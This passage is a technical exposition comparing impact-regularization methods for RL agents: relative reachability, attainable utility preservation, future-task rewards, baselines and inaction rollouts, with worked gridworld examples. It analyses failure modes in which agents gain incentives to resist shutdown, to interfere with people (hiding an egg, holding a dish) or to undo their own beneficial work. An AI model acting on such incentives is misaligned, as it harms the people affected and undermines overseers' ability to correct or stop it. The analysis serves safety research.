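Dividing the penalty by SCALE gives λ a fixed meaning. In most of the 2019 gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, and after that the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward. All the auxiliary Q-values for that final action are therefore 0, so PENALTY equals SCALE and their ratio is 1. The task reward is also 1, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ. As Turner and colleagues point out, an agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes the task this way, whichever auxiliary rewards the designer drew. The 2020 version has no such threshold, because doubling the auxiliary rewards doubles the penalty. Its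 default λ, which rises to 0.1 during training, is therefore not comparable with the 2019 paper's 0.67.

### Is relative reachability a special case?

Turner and colleagues describe relative reachability as a special case of their method, and Turner repeats this in the thesis. Krakovna and colleagues agree only for the case where each state has its own reward function, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and the agent cannot reach that state again later in the same episode.

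The claim is about the value functions. The published methods also differ in f. When Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability in their experiments, they changed the rewards and also switched to a loss-only f and the inaction baseline.

Take a reward that pays 1 for every step the agent spends in state x. Let c_x be the most that an agent starting in x can expect to collect, with discounting. This includes 1 for the first step, plus anything it earns by staying or coming back. An agent that starts in another state s collects nothing until it arrives, N steps later, and from then on it can expect c_x. Therefore

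V_x(s) = c_x · R(s; x)

This also holds in stochastic worlds, since c_x doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Every value difference for goal x is c_x times the difference in reachability, and the penalty for it scales by the same factor under either choice of f. So the claim depends on whether c_x is the same for all states.

If the agent can be in each state only once, every c_x is 1 and the two value functions are identical. Krakovna and colleagues give this condition, and their future-task paper guarantees it by making each goal state terminal, so that reaching it ends the imagined task.

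If the agent can stay in every state, as it can in the two-vase world by doing nothing, every c_x is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, all the values are ten times the reachabilities, so the loss-only penalty for breaking the first vase is 4.75 instead of 0.475. A penalty weight one tenth as large gives the same behavior, and the 2019 SCALE would cancel the factor by itself. The factor grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so these values have no undiscounted version unless the designer first multiplies them by 1 − γ, as Turner does in the thesis.

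The claim breaks down in a world with both kinds of state. Consider a dish on a conveyor belt. The agent can wait until the dish is on the third square, but it can't keep it there, because the belt moves on. Once the dish is gone, however, the agent can stay in the resulting state for as long as it likes. Suppose the first state is two steps away and the second is five, with γ = 0.9:

| Goal state | Reachability | c_x | Value of the reward |
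|---|---|---|---|
| Dish on the third square | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Dish gone | 0.59 | 10 | 5.9 |

If an action puts both states out of reach, the first is the larger loss under relative reachability, while the second is about seven times larger under attainable utility. No single constant converts one pair of numbers into the other. In an intermediate case, where a person paces back and forth past a waiting robot and the same state recurs every four steps, c_x is 1/(1 − γ⁴), or about 2.9.

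The equation also shows how to repair the claim. If the reward for being in x is 1/c_x instead of 1, the reward's value function is exactly R(s; x), whether x is fleeting, recurring or permanent. Attainable utility preservation accepts any reward function, so it can reproduce the value functions of relative reachability in every such world. But the designer would first have to work out c_x for every state.

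Krakovna and colleagues miss this distinction in an appendix on large state spaces. They define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for similar states. The agent earns a reward of e^(−δ) at every step, where δ is its distance from the target, and they multiply the discounted total by 1 − γ. They state that this equals ordinary reachability if only the exact target earns a reward. But their proof includes a reward for every step after the agent arrives, which is correct only if the agent can stay there. For the dish on the third square, the new version gives 0.081 instead of 0.81.

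Turner and colleagues emulated discounted reachability in their experiments with a simpler method than working out c_x. They gave the agent a reward of 1 for each target state and clipped the Q-values to the range from 0 to 1. Without clipping, an agent that can stay in the target has a value of 250 there for γ = 0.996. If the learning rule applies clipping at every update, the value in the target can't rise above 1, which reproduces the condition R(y; y) = 1. A state one step away then gets γ and a state two steps away gets γ², whether or not the agent can stay in the target.

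Clipping the values only after learning would not work. A permanent state n steps away would have a learned value of 250 × 0.996^n, which stays above 1 for more than 1,300 steps. Episodes in these gridworlds last at most 20 steps, so every permanent state within reach would be clipped to 1 and the discount would have no effect.

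## Future-task rewards in the general form

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to match intuitions about impact. Krakovna later described it on AXRP as a bit ad hoc. The future-task paper tries to derive a similar measure from an account of why side effects matter. On this account, they matter because the agent may have other work to do in the same place afterward. If it breaks the vase while carrying the box, it can't put flowers in the vase for a later dinner party. The broken vase wouldn't matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

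### Scoring an imagined next task

Krakovna and colleagues model this as the current task followed by an unknown one. The second task starts in whatever state the first ends in, because the environment does not reset between them. Every state is equally likely to be the second task's goal. Its only reward is 1 for reaching that goal, which ends the task.

The second task never takes place. The agent only imagines it, at each time step T of the current task:

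1. It supposes that the current task ends in its present state s_T.
2. It draws a goal state g_i at random, each with probability F(i) = 1/|S|.
3. It imagines following the best policy for reaching g_i. The score is γ^N if it arrives after N steps and 0 if it never arrives.
4. It repeats this for several goals and averages the scores.

The expected score for one goal is V_i(s) = E[γ^N], which is the reachability of g_i from s. The agent adds the following auxiliary reward to its task reward:

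r_aux(s_T) = β D(s_T) Σ_i F(i) V_i(s_T)

(The paper's pseudocode discounts from the start of the current task instead of the start of the imagined one, which would shrink the reward a second time at every later step. The formula doesn't do this.)

The factor D(s) is the probability that the current task ends in state s and the next one starts. It is 1 if s is terminal and 1 − γ otherwise. This treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues, so with γ = 0.9, the task has a 10 percent chance of ending at each non-terminal state.

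With this factor, the weights on the states the agent passes through add up to 1, however long the current task lasts. If the task takes two steps, the starting state has weight 0.1, the next state has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the final state has 0.9² = 0.81. The total auxiliary reward is therefore β times a weighted average of how well the agent could do next.

Krakovna and colleagues expect such simple goals to cover more complicated ones. An agent that has kept two vases intact, for example, can also do a task that needs both.

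A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, objected that the method requires an optimal policy for every possible goal, and argued that anyone who had all of those would probably also have a policy that avoids side effects. But "reach state g" fully specifies what the agent should do, leaving only the planning or learning needed to find a route, while "avoid side effects" specifies very little. The auxiliary reward is meant to fill that gap. The objection is stronger when applied to computation, since the exact method needs a value for every pair of states, as relative reachability does.

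The same reviewer asked whether the agent would ever cook an egg for breakfast, since a later task might need the egg for a cake. As with the omelette, the answer depends on β. Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task.

### The reference agent

A reward for keeping options open also gives the agent a reason to take away a person's sandwich, because eating it would remove options. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent's current state with the inaction baseline s'_T, the state that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached by now.

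The imagined task now includes a reference agent, which starts from s'_T while the agent starts from s_T. Both have the same goal, and each follows the policy that would be best for reaching it alone. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the agent receives its reward only when both have arrived.

Suppose the agent needs three steps and the reference agent needs five. With γ = 0.9, the agent scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, instead of the 0.73 it would score alone. If the agent needs seven steps, it scores 0.48, because the reference agent has to wait for it. If the person would have eaten the sandwich by default, the reference agent can never reach a goal state that contains it. The agent then scores 0 for every such goal, so it gains nothing by taking the sandwich.

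If N and N' are the numbers of steps the two need, the joint value is

V_i(s, s') = E[γ^max(N, N')] = Σ_n Σ_n' P(N = n) P(N' = n') γ^max(n, n')

The probabilities multiply because the two imagined runs are independent.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that this formula satisfies the Bellman equation for the pair, which relates the value now to the value one step later. If both agents are at the goal, N and N' are 0 and the value is 1, as required. Otherwise, each step reduces the larger of the two remaining times by one, even if one agent is already waiting, which contributes one factor of γ.

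The proposition also equates the formula with the optimal value, but the two can differ when chance is involved. Suppose the agent has two routes to a goal. The first reaches it in one step with probability 0.8 and otherwise never does, while the second always reaches it in five steps. For an agent on its own, the first route is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.59, so the best solo policy takes the first. If the reference agent is certain to need five steps, however, arriving early gains nothing. The first route is then worth 0.8 × 0.59 = 0.47, and the second is still worth 0.59.

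The proof assumes that the best policy for reaching the goal alone is also best for the pair. This is true in a deterministic world, where the shortest route is best in both cases. Where the assumption fails, the formula still gives the right value for the algorithm as published, in which both agents follow the solo policy.

### The link to relative reachability

In a deterministic world, N and N' are fixed numbers n and n'. Write V = γ^n for the agent's own value and V' = γ^n' for the reference agent's. Since γ is below 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller number:

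γ^max(n, n') = min(γ^n, γ^n') = min(V, V')

The smaller of two numbers is the second one minus any amount by which the first falls short of it:

min(V, V') = V' − max(V' − V, 0)

The subtracted term is the loss-only difference from relative reachability. Averaging over all goals gives

r_aux(s) = β D(s) [ (1/|S|) Σ_i V_i(s') − d(s; s') ]

where d(s; s') is the relative reachability penalty. The first term in the brackets is what the agent would receive in the baseline state itself. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* accordingly describes the method as rewarding similarity to a baseline instead of penalizing deviation from it.

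The two-vase world shows this with numbers. The baseline is s1, with both vases whole, the agent has broken vase 1, and γ is 0.9:

| Goal | Reference agent alone, from s1 | Agent alone, from s2 | Joint value | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (both whole) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s2 (vase 1 broken) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| s3 (vase 2 broken) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| s4 (both broken) | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |

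The reference agent alone would score 3.61/4 = 0.9025 on average, and the pair scores 1.71/4 = 0.4275. The difference is 0.475, the same as the relative reachability penalty for breaking one vase. The agent gets no credit for having a head start on the goals s2 and s4, because it has to wait for the reference agent. If it also breaks vase 2, s4 is the only goal left. The average joint value then falls to 0.2025 and the loss rises to 0.7, which also matches the relative reachability penalty.

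### Why the agent must not influence the baseline

Krakovna and colleagues state that the two methods produce the same incentives in deterministic worlds. This holds only if the agent cannot change the first term in the brackets, the average value of the baseline state. That term is constant with the starting-state baseline. With the inaction baseline it changes over time, but its value at any given step does not depend on what the agent has done.

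The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is different because it branches off from the agent's previous state. An agent that preserves its own options also preserves the baseline's, and it receives future-task reward for doing so.

In the sushi conveyor belt example, suppose the average value over all goals is 0.6 while the dish exists and 0.4 once the person has eaten it, and ignore any goals that become harder if the agent takes the dish. At the step where the agent takes it, the person has eaten the dish in the baseline state, so the joint value is 0.4, the same as for doing nothing. From the next step on, the baseline starts with the dish already saved, so the joint value is 0.6 at every step, compared with 0.4 if the agent had left the dish alone. The relative reachability penalty is 0 whether or not the agent takes the dish. Only the future-task reward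 gives the agent a reason to interfere, the same reason the reference agent was supposed to remove.

Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the future-task framework cannot represent the stepwise baseline, because the framework requires a baseline policy that doesn't depend on the agent's own policy. The equivalence therefore holds for relative reachability with the inaction baseline, as in its first version, but not for the stepwise version that Krakovna and colleagues published later.

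### What the factor D changes

The relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues has no factor D. The penalty is β·d at every step, including the last. If the task never ends, D is always 1 − γ, so relative reachability with a penalty weight of (1 − γ)β gives the same incentives as a penalty with the factor D and weight β.

It does matter if the task ends. Suppose the agent breaks vase 1, causes no further damage, and finishes some steps later. The total penalties below are discounted back to the moment the vase breaks, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9:

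| Task ends | Future-task loss | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 4 steps later | 0.475 | 1.95 |
| 9 steps later | 0.475 | 3.09 |

Under relative reachability, an agent that has broken something has an extra reason to finish quickly, because finishing stops the penalty, whereas the future-task reward penalizes it by the same amount no matter when it finishes. No choice of β makes the two penalties match throughout. Making β one tenth as large would match them before the final state, but the penalty in the final state would be ten times too small.

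D also lets the agent influence the first term in a changing world, because the agent can choose when to finish. Suppose the person eats the sushi at step 5, and the averages are again 0.6 before and 0.4 after. The first term contributes 0.6β in total if the agent finishes by step 4, but only about 0.48β if it finishes later. So the agent has a small incentive to finish before the person eats, even if it has caused no side effects and its relative reachability penalty is 0 either way. The paper's proof that the method avoids interference uses 1 − γ at every step, so it doesn't cover tasks that end. With a starting-state baseline, the first term always contributes the same total, so this incentive doesn't arise.

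Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) analyze the undiscounted case in *Be Considerate*. At γ = 1, D is 0 until the task ends and 1 in the final state, so only the final state counts. Their method adds a term at the end of the task for how well others could then pursue their goals. One version uses min(V(s), V(s_0)), where s_0 is the starting state. They show that in a deterministic world, at γ = 1, the future-task reward with a starting-state baseline is a special case of this version.

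They also warn that an agent could avoid a negative final term by never finishing the task. They prove that this can't happen at γ = 1 if every step of the task has a negative reward and the agent can finish from every state. Future-task values are never negative, so at γ = 1 the auxiliary reward gives the agent a reason to finish.

### Where chance separates the two methods

The step from γ^max(n, n') to min(V, V') fails if the number of steps is random. Suppose the goal is an open door, and the door's lock opens on the first try half the time and otherwise jams for good. The agent has done nothing, so it and the reference agent are in identical states. Ignoring the time it takes to try the lock, each has a value of 1/2, so min(V, V') is also 1/2. But the agent earns its reward only if both its own lock and the reference agent's open, and the two tries are independent, so the joint value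 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Relative reachability compares 1/2 with 1/2, so the difference is zero. The future-task reward, however, is 1/4 lower than the reference agent's own value, as if the agent had caused damage.

This matters because it changes what the agent gains by acting, rather than only subtracting a constant. If the agent repairs its lock so that it always opens, the joint value rises to 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. The agent doubles its reward for this goal by improving on the baseline, which the waiting rule was meant to prevent. If the agent succeeds with probability p and the reference agent with probability q, the joint value is p × q, which keeps rising with p even after p exceeds q, whereas min(p, q) would stop rising. Krakovna said on AXRP that the method's guarantee against interference doesn't quite work in stochastic worlds, and the lock is an example of how it can fail.

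The size of the gap depends on the kind of randomness. For the corridor robot with slipping wheels, the reachability of cell 3 from cell 2 is about 0.890, and two such robots have a joint value of about 0.881. The gap is small here because a slip only delays a robot by one step, whereas a jammed lock makes the goal permanently unreachable. The joint value is never higher than the smaller of the two separate values, so the future-task loss is at least as large as the relative reachability difference.

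Using the same random seed for both runs solves the problem for identical states, because both locks then open or jam together and the joint value is 1/2, but it doesn't restore the equivalence in general. Suppose the agent has swapped the lock for one that opens exactly when the old one would have jammed. Each lock still opens half the time, so relative reachability measures no loss, but the joint value is 0 because the two never open in the same run.

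When the world is deterministic and the auxiliary rewards in attainable utility depend only on the state, the three methods fit the general form as follows. The future-task column leaves out the term for the baseline's own value, which has no counterpart in the general form.

| Part of the formula | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation | Future-task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline s' | Inaction at first, later stepwise inaction | Stepwise inaction | Inaction |
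| Value functions V_x | Reachability of every state | Optimal values of n chosen reward functions | Reachability of every state |
| Weights w_x | 1/\|S\| | γ/SCALE(s) in 2019, γ/n in 2020 | D(s)/\|S\| |
| f(d) | max(d, 0) | \|d\| | max(d, 0) |

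## The baseline: interference and offsetting

The baseline determines which changes in the world count against the agent. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent takes the no-op. In a deterministic world, the three standard baselines at time t are:

- Starting state: s'_t = s_0
- Inaction: s'_t = I^t(s_0), the result of t no-ops in a row from the start
- Stepwise inaction: s'_t = I(s_{t−1}), the result of one no-op from the previous state

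Suppose a robot starts work at noon in a room with a wall clock and moves a box in the first minute. At ten past twelve, the starting-state baseline has the clock at noon and the box in its old place. The inaction baseline has the clock at ten past and the box in its old place. The stepwise baseline has the clock at ten past and the box in its new place, so the robot incurs a penalty for moving the box only in the minute when it does so. In a stochastic world, the inaction and stepwise baselines are random variables, as Naiff and Goel note, because the same no-ops can lead to different states.

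According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people's real goals. Using the starting state assumes that the world already suits those goals, as a tidy room might. Using inaction assumes that processes under way at the start will make the world suit them if the agent doesn't interfere. Using stepwise inaction assumes that these processes keep adjusting the world in response to the agent. If the robot leaves the box in a hallway and a person pushes it aside, the stepwise baseline includes the person's response, while the inaction baseline still has the box where it stood at noon.

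*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to expect something similar. Its reference is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and it argues that this usually carries information about what people want. Past human activity has improved the starting state, which supports the starting-state baseline. Continuing activity moves the world toward states that people prefer, which supports the inaction baseline. Human preferences also evolved to fit the world, which is why people want oxygen in the air although nobody put it there.

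A fourth candidate came up in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). It compares the outcome of an action with the "current state", meaning the state in which the agent chooses the action. Turner liked the idea but objected that it gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. For example, if the auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, its value is 10 for an agent that can still disable its off-switch and 0 for a switched-off agent. Measured from the current state, accepting shutdown therefore lowers the value by 10, while disabling the switch leaves it unchanged. If the baseline instead includes the shutdown that would follow from doing nothing, the agent incurs no penalty for accepting it.

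### A test for interference

Krakovna and colleagues turn the idea of interference into a formal test. They remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward r_aux (for a penalty, this is −β·d). The expected discounted total under a policy π is then

W_π(s_0) = E[Σ_t γ^t r_aux(s_t)]

Let π' be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. An agent without a task has an interference incentive if some other policy has a higher W than π'. Such an agent has no good reason to act, so any gain from acting must come from the auxiliary reward.

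In a deterministic world, any value-difference penalty with either inaction baseline passes this test. An agent that does nothing is always in the baseline state, so d is 0 at every step, and no policy can do better because d is never negative. With the starting-state baseline, d can grow while the agent does nothing, and the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping whatever causes the growth.

The smallest example has two states. In x0 a dish is on the table, and in x1 a person has eaten it. Doing nothing leads from x0 to x1, which is permanent, but the agent can also hold on to the dish and stay in x0. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 1/2 on each state, the relative reachability penalties are:

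| Baseline | Agent lets the person eat | Agent holds on to the dish |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.5 at every step | 0 |
| Current state | 0.5 once | 0 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0.05 at every step |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0.05 at every step |

The 0.05 arises because an agent holding the dish is one step further from x1 than it would be by default.

Krakovna and colleagues use this two-state world to show that the future-task reward without a reference agent fails the test. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that the next task's goal is x0 or x1. In x1 only the second goal is within reach, so the average value there is F(1). In x0 the agent has already reached the first goal and is one step from the second, so the average value is F(0) + γF(1). Both policies receive the same reward at the start. From then on, the discounted totals are:

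- Letting the person eat: γβF(1)
- Holding on to the dish: γβ(F(0) + γF(1))

The agent therefore has an incentive to interfere if F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With both goals equally likely and γ = 0.9, holding on to the dish gives the agent 0.855β and letting go gives it 0.45β. To remove this incentive, "dish eaten" would have to be at least ten times as likely a goal as "dish on the table", or a hundred times at γ = 0.99. The agent loses very little by waiting, since it can always let the person eat later.

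After the first step, the reference agent is in x1 and can never reach x0, so the joint value of the first goal is now 0 whatever the agent does. For the second goal, the joint value is 1 if the agent has let the person eat and 0.9 if it is still holding the dish. The totals become 0.45β for letting the person eat and 0.405β for holding the dish.

Proposition 2 of the future-task paper extends this result to every deterministic world. The proof takes four steps:

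1. At each time step, the joint value for a goal is γ^max(n, n'), where n and n' are the distances to the goal from the agent's state and from the baseline state.
2. Since max(n, n') is at least n' and γ is below 1, the joint value is at most γ^n'.
3. An agent that does nothing is in the baseline state itself, so n = n' and it receives exactly γ^n'.
4. Doing nothing is therefore at least as good as any other policy for every goal at every step. Averaging over goals and adding up the steps preserves this, so W_π(s_0) ≤ W_π'(s_0).

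The test doesn't cover an agent that has already departed from the baseline to do its task. Suppose there are two eggs, a person is about to eat one, and the agent's task is to make an omelette with the other. One auxiliary goal is to cook an egg tomorrow. If the agent did nothing, one egg would remain, but after the omelette and the person's meal there is none. Under the inaction baseline with a loss-only penalty, the agent can avoid this loss by hiding the second egg from the person. This is interference, even though the same penalty gives an agent without a task no reason to touch the eggs. An auxiliary goal that involved the person's meal would add a penalty for hiding the egg. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive even without such a goal, because the agent incurs the penalty for the omelette when it makes it and can't reverse that penalty later.

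### Average outcomes or the same luck

Step 3 of the proof fails when outcomes depend on chance, because two runs of doing nothing can end in different states. If the person knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time, the baseline could be the average over all runs or what would have happened in this particular run.

Suppose the vase has a value of 1 if whole and 0 if broken, and the loss-only penalty compares the actual result with the average baseline value, 0.9. If the person breaks the vase, an agent that did nothing receives a penalty of 0.9, the same as if it had broken the vase itself. Doing nothing has an average penalty of 0.09, because the person breaks the vase in 10% of runs. Keeping the person out has no penalty, so the agent has an interference incentive.

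Using the same random seed for the agent and the baseline removes this problem. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which doing nothing must be optimal for each seed separately.

Medicine poses the same choice between averages and individual cases. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write Y(a) for the outcome a patient would have under action a, and compare it with the outcome under a reference action a'. For patients in state x, the harm rate is

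HR(x; a, a') = P(Y(a) < Y(a') | x)

They also define a harm value, the average of max(Y(a') − Y(a), 0). This applies the loss-only rule for a single measure of value to each patient before averaging, with the reference action in place of the no-op. The harm rate, by contrast, counts every loss as 1 regardless of its size.

In their example, four patients face a choice between surgery and medication at each of two time steps. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each step it leaves half the patients worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and cuts the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4. Comparing average outcomes would reflect the one-point drop in the total but not the reduction in harm.

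Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. In the vase example, suppose two actions each break the vase in 10 percent of runs. If the breakages happen in the same runs, the harm rate of one action relative to the other is 0. It is 9 percent if the breakages are independent, and 10 percent if they never coincide. Data on how often each action breaks the vase fit all three cases equally well.

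Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes. For normally distributed outcomes with means r(a) and r(a'), their harm rate is

Φ((r(a') − r(a)) / σ), where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a'² − 2ρσ_aσ_a'

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and σ_a and σ_a' are the standard deviations of the two outcomes. If an action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36 percent when ρ = 0 and 13 percent when ρ = 0.9.

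Since data can't determine the correlation ρ, they recommend trying a range of values. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with a penalty weight of 5 on the harm rate. Their method's estimated harm rate was between 0.08 and 0.11, compared with 0.27 for a policy trained on outcomes alone. Its estimated outcome was between 5.1 and 5.2, compared with 6.1 for the outcome-only policy. The outcome-only policy has the same harm rate at all three values of ρ, although the formula makes harm rates depend on ρ, so these results don't show how much the choice of ρ matters.

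### Offsetting on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline avoids the most obvious interference but can make an agent undo its own work. In the belt vase world of Krakovna and colleagues, the episode lasts 20 steps and the agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt. Suppose the agent removes the vase at step 2, and that the vase would otherwise have broken at step 5. If the agent puts it back at step 4, the vase breaks at step 6. Suppose also that the agent receives a penalty of 1, with β included, at every step where the vase's situation differs from the baseline, and ignore discounting and the agent's own position.

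Under the inaction baseline, an agent that leaves the vase in safety receives a penalty at every step from 2 to 20, for a total of 19 penalties. If it puts the vase back, it is penalized only at steps 2 to 5, because from step 6 the vase is broken in both cases. Under the stepwise baseline, it is penalized once for taking the vase off and would be penalized again for putting it back.

| Baseline | Penalty if the vase stays safe | Penalty if put back | Total reward if safe | Total reward if put back |
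|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 19 | 4 | 31 | 46 |
| Stepwise inaction | 1 | 2 | 49 | 48 |
| Inaction, restarted after each reward | 1 | 18 | 49 | 32 |

Changing the penalty weight does not solve the problem. With a weight five times as large, the inaction agent would get −45 for leaving the vase safe and 30 for putting it back, so it would still rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back to break. A smaller weight narrows the gap between the two scores, but leaving the vase safe never scores higher.

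If the deviation measure does not penalize the rescue, the agent has nothing to offset. With undiscounted reachability and the loss-only rule, the penalty is 0, because an agent holding the vase can still put it back on the belt and so can reach every state it could have reached by default. Discounting creates a small loss because the broken-vase states now take longer to reach. The all-change rule also counts the gain, since the agent can now reach states with a whole vase that it could not have reached by default.

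Naiff and Goel see a greater danger in an agent undoing changes it made long ago. People may have since made decisions that rely on those changes, so reversing the changes could do severe harm. An agent might have old changes to undo because it made them before it had an impact penalty, or because its task reward outweighed the penalty at the time.

The last row of the table comes from a proposal in Vika's post. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the inaction baseline restarts from the agent's current state and applies no-ops. After the rescue, the vase is therefore safe in the baseline, so putting it back counts as damage for the 17 remaining steps. The method requires sparse rewards, because if the designer also gave small rewards for progress, the baseline would restart at each of them and resemble the stepwise baseline.

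Another remedy is to change the task reward. Suppose the agent earns r at every step while the vase is safely off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50. Leaving the vase off the belt is then worth 19(r − 1), while putting it back is worth 2r − 4, so the agent rescues the vase and keeps it safe whenever r is above 1. Krakovna and colleagues consider it reasonable to rely on the reward here, because keeping the vase intact is part of what the agent should do.

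*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* raises three objections to changing the reward to prevent offsetting. A reward high enough to prevent it may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of the rewarded states. Some tasks have no distinct state of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to resist shutdown. The stepwise baseline doesn't require changing the reward, but it also removes the incentive for useful offsetting, such as closing a door the agent has opened.

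### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines treat doing nothing as a reasonable default, which it is for a cleaning robot but not for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The all-change rule makes this worse by penalizing the agent for keeping the seat dry. If a dry seat has a value of 1 and a wet or wrecked one has a value of 0, keeping it dry differs from the baseline by 1, while spilling the coffee makes no difference.

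Starting the no-ops earlier does not always help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* describes an agent that takes over a moving car from a human driver, where doing nothing from the first step also ends in a crash. Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact proposal instead compares the world with one in which the agent was never switched on, so the human is still driving. Marklund and colleagues likewise give the world without the agent its own transition probabilities instead of deriving them from a no-op. Defining inaction as the agent's absence makes the baseline safe in the handover case, but the designer then needs a model of what people would do without the agent.

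A commenter on Vika's post asked whether an impact measure should evaluate the baseline, so that the agent would depart from a bad default (such as running over a pedestrian) and preserve a good one. Vika replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. For example, if someone dies while the agent sits undeployed, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

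This is a good answer for a baseline in which the agent was never deployed. It is weaker for the stepwise baseline, because the car may be approaching the bend only because the agent drove it there. The agent would then have caused the crash, but the baseline would still filter it out.

A designer can replace the no-op with a safer default, such as following the road. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* points out that writing such a default takes expert knowledge and time, and considers safe baselines for continuous control an unsolved problem. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy as the default and letting the agent improve on it. That policy would encode what normally happens, so the baseline would include some judgment about good driving.

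### Chaotic environments

In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state far from either inaction baseline. This happens even when the baseline branches from the previous state, because a single action is enough to make the two futures diverge. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* distinguishes typical actions, which many tasks require, from atypical ones. If the world is highly sensitive to ordinary movement, the penalty stops the agent from working, but if it is sensitive only to something like firing a weapon, the penalty can prevent that action with little loss of usefulness.

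For value-difference measures, the damage depends on the goals. A slightly different pattern of clouds barely changes how well an agent can carry a box to the door, so a penalty based on that goal stays small. Relative reachability with exact states as goals is affected much more. In the extreme case, the agent can no longer reach any state that it could have reached from the baseline, because every one of them includes weather that will now never occur. The penalty is then already at its maximum, so it would be no higher for flattening a city than for waving an arm.

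Armstrong and Levinstein recommend describing the world in coarser features to avoid such problems. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* responds that coarse features can be chaotic too, as in the weather, and that an advanced system might switch to finer features to improve its predictions. Using the same random seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem either, because whether the person walks into the room may depend on whether the agent moved a minute earlier. Even a perfect simulation could then compare a run in which the vase falls with one in which nobody comes in.

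## Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline restarts from the agent's previous state at every step, so it soon includes whatever the agent has set in motion. This prevents offsetting but hides damage that takes time to appear. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing, so when it lands, the baseline contains a broken vase too.

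### The dropped vase

Suppose the agent lets go of the vase at step 1 and the vase lands at step 3. Let the value be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken:

| Step | Agent's state | Stepwise baseline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vase falling | Vase still in the agent's hand | 0 |
| 2 | Vase falling | Vase falling | 0 |
| 3 | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 |

The agent has destroyed a vase without any penalty.

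If the values measure what the agent can still achieve, the example also requires that the agent be able to save the vase after letting go. Without that ability, the value of "keep the vase whole" drops to 0 as soon as the agent lets go, and the plain comparison records the full loss at step 1. If the agent can open a net under the vase at any moment before it lands, the value stays at 1 until step 3, as in the table. So with optimal value functions, the plain stepwise baseline misses damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't. The vase on a conveyor belt in Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 paper is such a case, because the agent can take the vase off before it reaches the end.

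An inaction rollout is the predicted sequence of states if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. To account for delayed effects, the rollout from the current state is compared with the rollout from the baseline. At step 1, the vase in the current state's rollout falls for two states and then stays broken, while in the baseline's rollout the agent keeps holding it. The rollouts therefore differ as soon as the agent lets go, before any damage has happened.

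### The rollout value

To turn a whole rollout into one number, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V_x(s) with a rollout value:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k V_x(I^k(s))

Here k runs from 0 upward, and I^k(s) is the state after k no-ops from s. The weights (1 − γ)γ^k add up to 1, so RV_x is an average of V_x along the rollout in which earlier states count for more. It is the expected value of V_x if someone switches the agent off and then, at each step, has a probability of 1 − γ of switching it back on to pursue goal x. The penalty keeps the general form, with RV_x in place of V_x:

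d(s; s') = Σ_x w_x f(RV_x(s') − RV_x(s))

For the falling vase with γ = 0.9, the values along the rollout are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The baseline's rollout value is 1. With a weight of 1, the penalty at step 1 is therefore 0.81. It is zero at steps 2 and 3, because the current state and the baseline are then the same.

The agent doesn't have to add up an infinite series. Separating the first term from the rest gives

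RV_x(s) = (1 − γ)V_x(s) + (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^k V_x(I^k(s))

Every remaining term contains at least one factor of γ and starts from I(s), the state after one no-op. Taking out that factor leaves the rollout value of I(s):

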